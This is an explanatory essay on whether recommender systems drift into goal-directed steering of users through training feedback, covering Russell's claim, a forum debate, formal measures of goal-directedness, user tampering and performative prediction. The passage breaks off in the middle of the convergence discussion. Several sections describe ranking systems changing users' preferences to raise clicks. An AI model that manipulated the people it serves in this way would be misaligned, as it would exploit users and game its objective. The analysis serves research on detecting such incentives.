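# Can ranking and recommendation systems drift into goal-directed behavior through feedback?

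## How ranking systems learn from users, and the claim that they steer them

A ranking system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to them. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Companies train these systems on records of what people click, watch and share. People can only click on what a system has shown them, so its choices affect the data used in the next round of training, which creates a feedback loop. Some researchers think this loop trains ranking systems to change their users, making them easier to please or predict. Others answer that the known effects are small, or that they can be explained without assuming the systems have any such goal.

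### How a feed is made

A large platform may have billions of items to choose from when someone opens its app. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides this choice into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then selects a set of candidates, gives each one a score, and adjusts the resulting order.

Picking candidates has to be fast and use little computation. A common method gives every user and item a position in an abstract space, placing users near the kinds of items they tend to respond to. The system then keeps each item whose similarity to the user passes a threshold. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes this stage as favoring recall over precision, meaning that it is better to keep some irrelevant items than to lose a good one, since a slower and more thorough model will evaluate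 the remaining items. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* puts the number of remaining items at a few hundred.

The slower model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. Those responses (clicks, likes, replies, watch time and so on) go by the collective name of engagement. The score is then typically a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

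The model supplies the probabilities, and people at the company choose the weights. Suppose a holiday photo has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a comment, while a political post has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10, the photo scores 0.07 and the political post 0.12, so the political post ranks first. If a comment counts only 2, the photo ranks first, with 0.054 to the political post's 0.04. Real scores include other signals too. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) mentions signals such as the credibility of a source, which companies add partly because engagement may not reflect what is valuable. Newer "generative" recommenders, which predict a user's next item much as a language model predicts the next word, keep the same division of labor. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) has one task for retrieving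 candidates and another for estimating the response to each.

Companies want revenue and users who stay for years, but they build ranking systems on clicks and likes. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, this is because nobody has a good way to measure how showing one post at one moment affects a company's long-term aims, whereas engagement provides feedback on every post. Engineers know that engagement is a stand-in for those aims and correct for this by hand. For instance, the last stage of the pipeline often breaks up runs of similar items, because a monotonous feed can be more engaging today and still drive people away over time.

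As the user scrolls, the system logs their behavior. AFP's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) lists age, job, location and marital status among the data a feed may use, but records of behavior soon outnumber these details. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves more than half a million records, assuming that videos average 20 seconds and the user skips half of them.

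These records contain no response to anything the system didn't show, and they are skewed because people pay more attention to the top of a feed whatever is there. They also leave out motives. Watch time alone cannot reliably show whether a person finished a video because they enjoyed it, because it frightened them or because they wanted to check whether it was true, as *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out. In October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words, though it combines those descriptions with the existing signals. Engineers still retrain the model on these records, and the retrained model produces the next feed.

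### Predicting, experimenting and planning ahead

The simplest way to learn from the log is supervised prediction. Each past case consists of a user, an item, some context and an outcome, such as a click or no click. Training adjusts the model until its forecasts fit the outcomes as closely as possible. If the model gave a click the probability p, a standard penalty is −log p when the user clicked and −log(1 − p) when the user didn't. A confident mistake therefore gets a large penalty, and a hesitant forecast gets some penalty even when it leans the right way. Training rewards accuracy, and the clicks come from a separate step that sorts the items with the best forecasts first.

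A model that learns only from past choices may have little evidence about whether someone would like chess videos if the system has never shown them one. Bandit methods address this by experimenting. They are named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. A crude bandit method shows the item with the best record nine times out of ten and a random item the tenth time, updating the records as it goes. Better methods take the user and the context into account and experiment most where the uncertainty is greatest. Trying out new types of content can reveal an interest, but the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that it may also create one.

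Reinforcement learning brings in what happens afterwards. It treats the user's present situation as a state, the recommendation as an action and the response as a reward, and it allows for the possibility that an action changes the state in which the next one takes place. Training favors the actions with the highest expected total:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count.

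Training is myopic if it credits a recommendation only with the user's immediate response. Long-horizon training also gives credit for what the user does later, so it can favor a different item. For example, suppose item A has a 10% chance of a click and doesn't affect later clicks, while item B has a 6% chance but raises the chance for every later item to 12%. Myopic training favors A. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, showing items like A forever is worth 0.10 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.00 discounted clicks, while starting with B is worth 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.12 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.14. Starting with B is worth more for any γ above two thirds.

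That sum does not depend on how B had its effect. The user's reaction to B may have revealed a taste they already had, which helps the system choose better. This is learning, where the system does better by fitting users as they are. But B may instead have changed the taste itself. Doing better by moving users to a state in which the objective is easier to meet is called steering.

Supervised and bandit methods are usually myopic and reinforcement learning usually isn't, but there are exceptions. Reinforcement learning with γ set to 0 is myopic, while a supervised model that predicts whether someone will come back tomorrow gives today's item credit for a later event. Companies do tune their feeds for such outcomes, including session length and return visits per day, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

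### Russell's claim

The best-known version of the claim that ranking systems steer people comes from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, warns in the book about the danger of giving a machine a fixed objective that differs from what people really want. Social media is his early example, and he finds it all the more telling because the algorithms involved "aren't particularly intelligent".

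Russell starts from a system designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents. He writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than just to present items the user likes to click on. More predictable users can be shown items they are likely to click on, which brings in more money. He thinks people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, though he allows that there may be articles, hard for him to imagine, that die-hard centrists reliably click on. On his account, the algorithm, like any rational entity, learns to alter its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its reward. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

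Predictable users can bring a platform more clicks because the system can better match posts to what they want, though a person who predictably ignores everything brings in none. Suppose someone wants only sport on half of all days and only cooking on the other half, and nothing in the data shows which kind of day it is. A system with one slot to fill gets a click half the time. If that person comes to want sport every day, the system gets a click every time, even though the person is no keener on clicking than before. There is plenty of room for such gains. By the Knight First Amendment Institute's figures, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok, because people are not that predictable.

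Russell put the mechanism somewhat differently in a later interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). There the system sends a person a chain of content that turns them into somebody more *susceptible* to clicking on whatever comes next, which suggests a greater readiness to click as well as a narrower taste. Each nudge is small, but hundreds of nudges a day can move someone a long way. He also attached a condition that the book's passage lacks. The algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", while the records that would settle the question, trillions of events a week, sit with the companies, out of researchers' reach. (Russell also belonged to a Berkeley team whose work on recommenders that shape preferences CITRIS, a University of California research institute, has publicized.)

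### A request for evidence

In April 2021 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff responded to the book's passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could and would behave as Russell describes, but he was surprised by the claim that this is already happening. He reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, so with the algorithms of the time, any benefit from doing it would be obscured by random noise and by the much larger benefit of showing people what they already want to click on.

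Freitas-Groff also distinguished between learning about something new and a change in preferences. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel they had never heard of, they may well click on the follow-up videos, so a system could gain by introducing people to channels with many follow-ups. Their behavior has become more predictable, but perhaps only because they now know about something they would always have liked. Freitas-Groff read Russell as also claiming a preference shift, meaning a change in what a person wants even when the information available to them is held constant. He asked whether anyone had evidence of that, preferably empirical.

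He asked the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, under the name zdgroff (2021). The answers were few and short, but they cover most of the disagreement. A commenter called reallyeli asked why anyone should prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one. In the simpler explanation, people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows them more of it. This may well make them more extreme and reinforce the cycle, but that change in them is not why the system behaves as it does. Freitas-Groff replied that he also favored the simpler explanation and couldn't work out why Russell rejected it.

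Another commenter, nora, defended Russell, arguing that the pressure toward the behavior he describes is strong if human preferences are malleable in the way he supposes and recommenders are powerful enough to detect this. Nora thought both conditions probably hold.

SamClarke was puzzled by the thread's talk of intention. A company deploys the model that did best on the measure used in training, so if changing users is a good way to do well on that measure, SamClarke asked, does it matter whether the model "intends" to radicalize anybody? In reply, reallyeli asked instead what best explains why this model was selected, and whether that explanation involves a change in users' preferences. One example was whether training would still select a model that serves extreme content if such content did *not* make people's views more predictable, and reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme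 content also gets clicks in the short term.

Ozzie Gooen argued from the effects of news media. There are many stories of people transformed by partisan news, and if news channels change what people want, an algorithm that leads people to those channels seems to do so too. He also thought the line between preferences and information was thin, since it is hard to say, for example, which side a disagreement about abortion falls on. Freitas-Groff thought the inference from news channels to algorithms was less straightforward. News changes people through long exposure, so a system would have to recommend partisan news videos repeatedly, and the clicks on those videos would surely count for far more in training than any later change in the viewer.

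The thread produced one piece of evidence about a real system, a paper Flodorner pointed to in which Facebook had tried deep reinforcement learning to decide on notifications. Facebook used a method called DQN, which estimates the long-run value of each action, and that implies at least some planning ahead. Whether the system had an incentive to change users' preferences would depend on whether the data it used to describe a user's state was causally connected to those preferences. Flodorner couldn't tell from the paper whether a myopic bandit would have worked as well, but was still considerably more worried after finding it.

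Freitas-Groff proposed giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become more predictable. He conceded that this experiment would not distinguish new preferences from new information, and reallyeli objected that it also would not show why the algorithm acted as it did. Instead, reallyeli suggested offering a system two items, one likely to get a click and the other less likely to, but more polarizing for those who do click.

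### The argument in five premises

Russell's passage runs several claims together, and the people in the thread were often answering different ones. Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. What a ranking system shows people changes them.
2. Some of those changes raise the system's score.
3. The training process can detect this and reinforce the recommendations responsible.
4. A system trained in this way counts as goal-directed, in the sense that training selected its behavior because of an outcome the behavior brings about, and the behavior would change if it no longer had that outcome.
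5. The systems that companies actually run meet these conditions.

Nobody in the exchange rejects premise 1 outright, but they disagree about what changes in people. Russell and Gooen mean opinions and wants, while Freitas-Groff readily grants changes in what people know and asks for proof of anything deeper. Misinformation researchers have a similar dispute about beliefs, and Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes the findings on short-term effects as mixed.

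The disagreement over premise 2 is mostly about the size of the effect. Russell accepts the premise on the grounds that people with extreme views are easier to predict. Freitas-Groff can accept that making people more predictable brings some gain and still think it tiny compared with the gain from giving them what they already want. That doubt also applies to premise 3, because training cannot reinforce an advantage too small to distinguish from noise. Nora expects recommenders to be strong enough to find it. The simpler explanation from reallyeli challenges premise 3 in a different way, because immediate clicks would be enough to reinforce extreme content whether or not the training signal included anything about the user's later behavior.

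People who may agree on everything else disagree about premise 4. Russell compares the algorithm to a rational entity. SamClarke doubts that any deployed model has goals but thinks the worry about changed users doesn't depend on models having them, and reallyeli thinks the interesting part of Russell's claim is the "because".

Freitas-Groff and Russell disagree most clearly about Premise 5. Freitas-Groff accepts the whole mechanism for some sufficiently sophisticated system, but asks for evidence that Facebook or YouTube is running one. Flodorner's notification system is a possible but uncertain example. Russell asserted in 2019 that the mechanism was already operating. By 2022 he was basing the claim on models and asking the companies to open their records.

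## What would count as a goal in a ranking system

Someone who says that a feed is trying to make people more extreme could be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They may mean that the feed merely has this effect, that it has an incentive to produce it, that training selected its policy (the rule by which it picks a recommendation in each situation) because of the effect, or that the system plans to produce it.

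| Claim | What it means for a feed and extreme views | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The feed makes users more extreme | A randomized comparison of people with different feeds |
| Incentive | A policy that made users more extreme could score higher than any policy that left their views alone | The objective, plus facts about how people respond once their views have changed |
| Selection | Training arrived at this policy because it makes users more extreme | A second round of training in which posts cannot have that effect |
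| Planning | The system represents how posts change views, and uses this to choose posts | A look inside the model, or its behavior in situations unlike those in training |

A feed that keeps people up at night affects them, but it has an incentive to tire them only if tired people click more than rested ones. Even when there is an incentive, training may not select for the behavior. A cashier has an incentive to steal from the till but usually doesn't, and training that credits a post only with the immediate click can miss a later gain completely. Selection can also happen without planning, as when moths on sooty trees came to have dark wings because birds ate the pale ones.

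Freitas-Groff's proposed experiment, which gives one group a recommender and the other none, tests only for an effect. Premise 4 is about selection, since it ties a goal to the reason a behavior was selected. Planning is the hardest of the four to establish from outside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as systems become more capable, good behavior becomes weaker evidence of their aims, because a system with the wrong aims may be helpful for as long as helping serves those aims. Its evaluation therefore covers internal representations as well as behavior.

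### Treating a system as if it had reasons

The most permissive account of goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to work from its physics. The second is to work from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires.

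Dennett applies the intentional stance to thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they "believe" the room is warm enough, and even to lightning. An electrician once explained to him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and this was a workable guide to protecting a water pump. Similarly, anyone who supposes that a river wants to reach the sea by the easiest way will predict a good deal of the course it cuts. Dennett grants that some such cases are little more than figures of speech, but he excludes the lectern in his lecture room. It might desire above all to stay where it is, but everybody already knew it would stay there, so the desire adds no predictive power. In his view, people are free to take the stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact.

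On Dennett's account, a feed can easily have goals, so the question is which goals it has. "It wants clicks today" and "it wants extreme users" both predict that the feed will show extreme posts to people who click on them. The first also predicts that the feed will show bread recipes to people who click on those, so it does better by Dennett's standard of predictive success.

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who considers himself an ally of Dennett, thinks the standard is too loose. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) he adds a "unity condition", under which talk of wants is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, the chemical is enough to explain the behavior. An animal meets the condition if it responds to many kinds of situation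 with many kinds of movement, and these have in common only that the movements tend to bring it food. A thermostat fails because it has one kind of input and one kind of output. (*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that a thermostat is an agent, because it compares a temperature with a setting and weighs nothing.) A river fails too, since it only flows downhill. Bennett does accept that natural selection resembles a thinker closely enough to justify talk of Mother Nature's "plans".

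Applying the condition to a feed means looking at what its choices have in common. If they share only a high chance of being clicked, they are evidence of a goal of getting clicks. To be evidence of a goal of making users extreme, the choices would have to include quite different things for different people, some of them not especially popular, and have in common only that they pushed those people toward extremes.

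Some accounts require much more. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that the most basic goal is one a system generates itself by keeping itself in existence, and that goal-directedness does not reduce to a target a designer assigns to a machine. On this account, a ranking system trained on clicks would have no goal of its own, whatever it did to its users. That conclusion does not answer Russell's question.

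### Whether it would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow, but it isn't an agent by this definition because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

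The worked example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips more often than not, it will do best by heading away from the cheese. The mouse's rule for moving therefore depends on what its movements lead to. The method can also distinguish ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that position mattered to it only as a means.

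Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy that has finished training is generally not an agent, because it no longer adapts, but the training process is. They regard this as an insight, since simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Natural selection is a good example of a process that adapts in this way. When the air cleared and dark wings stopped hiding moths from birds, pale moths became common again, although no single moth changed color. Water has no such history of adjustment and takes the easiest path downhill, wherever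 it leads.

A feed that shows extreme posts because people click on them today meets the criterion for some outcomes but not others. If extreme posts stopped getting clicks, retraining would drop them, so the feed and its training are goal-directed toward clicks. If the posts still got clicks but no longer made anyone more extreme, retraining on immediate clicks would leave the feed unchanged, so the extremism is a by-product.

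Kenton and colleagues also discuss an earlier proposal for recommenders, from a group that included their co-author Tom Everitt. It would reward a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks, in the hope of removing any incentive to change the user. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on how the model is made. If engineers build it from past clicks, as they usually do, then the way people change in response to posts affects the model, and the model affects the policy. Kenton and colleagues read this dependence as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way, though they think Everitt's group probably had another kind of model in mind. They also concede that what their method identifies as a decision or an aim depends on which variables the researcher puts in the diagram.

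### A matter of degree

An agent under that criterion is something a system either is or isn't. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number instead. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, the measure is

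MEG = max E[log π\*(choice) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Each π\* models something that pursues the goal with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. Taking the maximum selects the skill level that best predicts the real choices, and E is the average over those choices. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

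The score is also 0 whenever a system cannot affect the outcome in question. A feed that had no influence on its users' views could not be goal-directed toward changing them, however extreme its posts. Among systems that can affect the outcome, even very simple ones can get the top score. A thermostat that never errs gets it for keeping a room warm, and so does water that always takes the lower of two channels, if a researcher treats that as a choice.

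Suppose a feed repeatedly chooses between a mild post and an extreme one, and picks the extreme one 80% of the time because it tends to get more clicks. Suppose extreme posts also push people's views a little in one direction. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the feed then scores 0.19 for making its users extreme, the same score as the mouse with its cheese. The size of the push doesn't matter, because rescaling a goal doesn't change its score. MacDermott and colleagues recognize the general problem that a measure of behavior under existing conditions can credit a system with goals that merely coincide with its real ones. They suggest that testing systems under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate the two.

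They offer the measure for cases like a recommender suspected of influencing users' preferences in an unknown direction. The researcher names the variables, such as a user's tastes, and an algorithm searches for the goal over those variables that best predicts the system's choices. They also prove that if a decision can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the outcome. So if today's post can affect next month's clicks only by changing the user, the system must score at least as high for changing the user as for pursuing those clicks.

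Achieving an easy goal is weak evidence that a system is pursuing it. In a small grid game, MacDermott and colleagues trained the best possible policy for reaching a target, and its score for that target fell from 37.8 when the target was one square to 18.9 when it covered four squares in each direction. Similarly, if almost any popular feed would make people somewhat more predictable, finding that a particular feed does so is weak evidence that this is its goal. The measure also requires researchers to run different policies in the system's environment, so a log of past recommendations isn't enough.

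A ranking system that has little or no effect on its users may still have the goal of changing them, but be bad at pursuing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what an agent achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. By this measure, an agent with limited abilities counts as fully goal-directed if it makes full use of them.

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), they ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They add that the calculations become intractable when two agents adapt to each other, as a feed and its users always do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that measuring against stated candidate goals makes the interpretation explicit. That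 seems a fair answer for ranking systems, where a few candidates (clicks now, clicks this year, more predictable users) cover most of the dispute, but it doesn't make the calculations tractable.

### Training in a world where tastes stay put

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call steering by a recommender "user tampering" and define it as influencing people's opinions or tastes to increase later engagement. They represent these as a hidden variable that the system never observes directly but that affects what users do next.

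Their Definition 1 covers the incentive. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect the hidden variable and doing so would raise its expected reward. This leaves open whether any real training process would find the opportunity. Definition 2 covers what a system has actually learned. Let π be the learned policy, and let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The system "exploits" user tampering if there is at least one state s in which

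π(s) ≠ π′(s)

This is close to the evidence the selection claim needs. Researchers can get it in a simulation by training the system twice, but on a live platform nobody can switch off the effect of posts on people.

Definition 2 correctly excludes the feed that shows extreme posts because they get clicks today, as long as users' tastes stay the same, since training would favor those posts whether or not they could affect tastes. But it also applies to short-sighted learners that change people by accident and then adapt to the change. Suppose a user clicks on 8% of cooking posts and 7% of political ones. While the system is trying out both, the political posts happen to increase the user's interest in politics, and their click rate rises to 10%. Training that looks only at immediate clicks now favors politics. If posts could not affect tastes, it would have stayed with cooking, so by Definition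 2 the system exploits user tampering, even though no post got credit for changing the user.

The definition would apply even if the accident had reduced the system's clicks. If the user had instead grown tired of cooking posts, so that the rate for them fell to 5%, the system would have switched to politics at 7% and done worse than before. The river's course also depends on its own earlier effects. Water runs along the channel that earlier water cut, and many rivers would run elsewhere if water couldn't wear away rock. A similar doubt applies to the user model built from past clicks that Kenton and colleagues discuss. Its policy depends on how people change, but so would the policy of a system that was only keeping up with them.

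*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that handles such accidents better. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that other action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. Now suppose that a user is going to become more extreme whatever the feed shows. A feed that picks extreme posts to get clicks today would keep picking them, so it doesn't intend the change in the user. But a feed that picks unpopular posts in order to change the user would now do better with popular ones, so it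 does intend the change.

### Giving up clicks now for more later

Following people's tastes can't explain what that last feed does. A system that only follows tastes, wherever those tastes came from, shows people what they are most likely to click on now. A system that steers may pass over that post for one that gets fewer clicks today but leaves the person easier to please later. Choosing item B in the earlier example, with its 6% chance of a click against 10% for item A, made this trade-off. The policy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation also makes it early on, when it shows left-wing users right-wing posts that they seldom click on.

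A ranking system might choose a low-scoring post by mistake, because engineers added a rule to vary the feed, or as an experiment to learn what the user likes. The choice alone is therefore not enough to show a goal. Researchers can rule out experiments by giving the system full information about the user's tastes. If training still favors accepting a lower score now for a later gain, and stops favoring it when posts cannot change the user, the later gain must come from changing the user. This is enough to show steering but doesn't prove planning, because training can build such behavior into a policy that contains no model of the user.

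Rivers never pass this test, because water doesn't climb a ridge to reach a deeper valley on the other side. A simple thermostat also fails, because it responds only to the present temperature. Natural selection passes within the span of a lifetime, since it has produced salmon that delay breeding for years while they grow, but it can't favor a trait that leaves an animal with fewer descendants now because the species will need that trait in a million years.

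Steering doesn't always require a sacrifice. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show comedy, drama or something addictive to a person who prefers either comedy or drama. Matching the person's preference and showing something addictive both earn the full reward, because the person watches either one. If addictive videos also made people watch more next month, long-horizon training would favor them for that reason, and the system would lose none of today's watch time. An observer who looked only for sacrifices would miss this steering.

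### Whether the word "goal" adds anything

In the 2021 thread, SamClarke asked whether it matters if a model "intends" to radicalize anybody. The question reflects a more general objection that describing a system as having goals may only suggest that it has a mind, since engineers can already write down its objective and researchers can measure the harm it does.

A feed can harm people without having a goal or any incentive to change them, and a feed that does steer people may change them in ways they want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) opposes a general ban on recommenders that change preferences, because users often consent to the change. It proposes that systems learn what people want their own preferences to be.

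Attributing a goal to a system helps us predict what it will do under new conditions. Bennett gives the example of predicting that an animal "will go after that rabbit somehow". Suppose a platform removes extreme political posts. If the feed showed them because they got immediate clicks, retraining will replace them with whatever gets the next most clicks, which might be football. If training had selected them because they made people predictable, retraining may well produce the same result another way, such as by showing someone a single hobby until they want little else, even though a mixed feed would get more clicks this week. We couldn't tell these cases apart from the engineers' stated objective, which may be "maximize clicks" in both, or from a record of the harm done before the ban.

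Finding another route is only weak evidence of a goal, since a dammed river does it too. But the river's routes all run downhill from wherever the water is, whereas political outrage and an endless supply of model trains have little in common except their effect on the viewer. Kenton and colleagues' point about frozen policies also limits the prediction. A policy that nobody retrains may go on ranking the remaining posts exactly as before, so any search for a new route has to come from training.

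## Learning and steering in the theory of performative prediction

If any search for new ways to move users has to come from training, it helps to know what ordinary retraining does when a model's predictions change the data. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because a forecast published with enough authority and reach makes people act differently and so changes the outcome it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field that studies such effects, gives two modern examples. If a model predicts that someone will like a video and the platform therefore displays it prominently, the person is more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts have the opposite effect, since drivers soon fill a road that an app shows as clear.

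Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in 1954, as did Herbert Simon. They showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied election forecasts that lead voters to join the favorite or rally to the underdog. Let R(θ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces θ, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph runs without a break from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

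Suppose a user clicks on a post with probability 0.2 + 0.5θ when a ranking system predicts θ, perhaps because a higher prediction moves the post up the feed. The user clicks 20% of the time if the system predicts 0 and 70% of the time if it predicts 1. Only a prediction of 0.4 is accurate, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Such a point must exist whenever the click probability is a continuous function of the prediction, but training may not find it, and some other prediction might serve the system better.

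### Retraining on a user who responds

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. The standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. They replaced it with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model θ. Write Risk(θ, D) for the model's average loss, or prediction error, on data from the distribution D. The *performative risk* is then the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

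PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it brings about. Engineers who retrain a stable model on that data get the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, because the data never give engineers a reason to change the model.

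In the click example, let the loss be the squared difference between the prediction and what happens, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. For a user who clicks with probability p, the average loss is

p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = p − 2pθ + θ²

This is lowest when θ = p, so training on a fixed click rate leads to an honest forecast. But here p is 0.2 + 0.5θ, and substituting that makes the squared terms cancel:

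PR(θ) = 0.2 + 0.1θ

The stable prediction of 0.4 has a loss of 0.24. The optimal prediction is 0, with a loss of 0.20. This prediction is wrong, since the user still clicks 20% of the time, but it has a lower loss because someone who clicks 20% of the time is easier to predict than someone who clicks 40% of the time.

Now suppose that engineers happen to start at the optimum and retrain on the latest clicks.

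| Prediction | Loss expected from the old data | Click rate it produces | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.30 | 0.220 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.35 | 0.230 |
| 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| 0.40 (the limit) | 0.240 | 0.40 | 0.240 |

Each round of training is expected to improve the result but makes it worse. The process ends at 0.4, where the expected and actual results agree. In this case, plain retraining moves away from predictable users, so it does not search for them.

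Predicting 0, the optimum for accuracy, would also be bad for business, since the click rate is half what it is at 0.4. If the loss counted missing clicks instead of wrong predictions, the best choice would be to predict 1, which gets clicks 70% of the time. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) focus on accuracy but note that the distinction between learning and steering also applies to other objectives.

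### Splitting the risk

That difference has an exact form. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Adding and subtracting the replacement's loss on current data gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the loss on people as they are now, and reducing it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by people's response to the new model, and reducing it is steering.

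Switching from the stable prediction of 0.4 to the optimum of 0 raises the learning term from 0.24 to 0.40, because 0 is a poor forecast for a user who clicks 40% of the time. The steering term is −0.20, because the user then clicks less. The two terms sum to 0.20, which is below the original 0.24, so the gain from making the user more predictable outweighs the worse fit to the present user. Retraining reduces only the learning term. When it moved the prediction from 0 to 0.2, it cut that term from 0.20 to 0.16 but did not account for the 0.06 that the user's response would add.

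A smaller change would be much harder to notice. Lowering the prediction from 0.40 to 0.39 raises the learning term by only 0.0001 and lowers the steering term by 0.0011. The learning term is at its minimum at a stable point, so small moves away from that point barely increase it. A training process that could detect the steering term might therefore begin to steer with hardly any visible rise in the learning term.

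The retrained model depends on how the user responds. If the click rate had stayed at 20%, training would have stopped at 0.2 instead of going on to 0.4. If the user's response came from a change in taste, this would be another accident that counts as user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, from any start, if

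ε < γ / β

The three numbers describe how strongly people respond and how the loss is shaped. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. In the click example, raising the prediction by 0.1 raises the click rate by 0.05, so ε is 0.5.

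The number β measures smoothness. If a data point moves, the slope of the loss (which determines which way training adjusts the model) changes by at most β times the distance moved. Strong convexity, measured by γ, means the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ. There is therefore a single best model, and a small change in slope can move it only a little. For squared error in the click example, β and γ are both 2.

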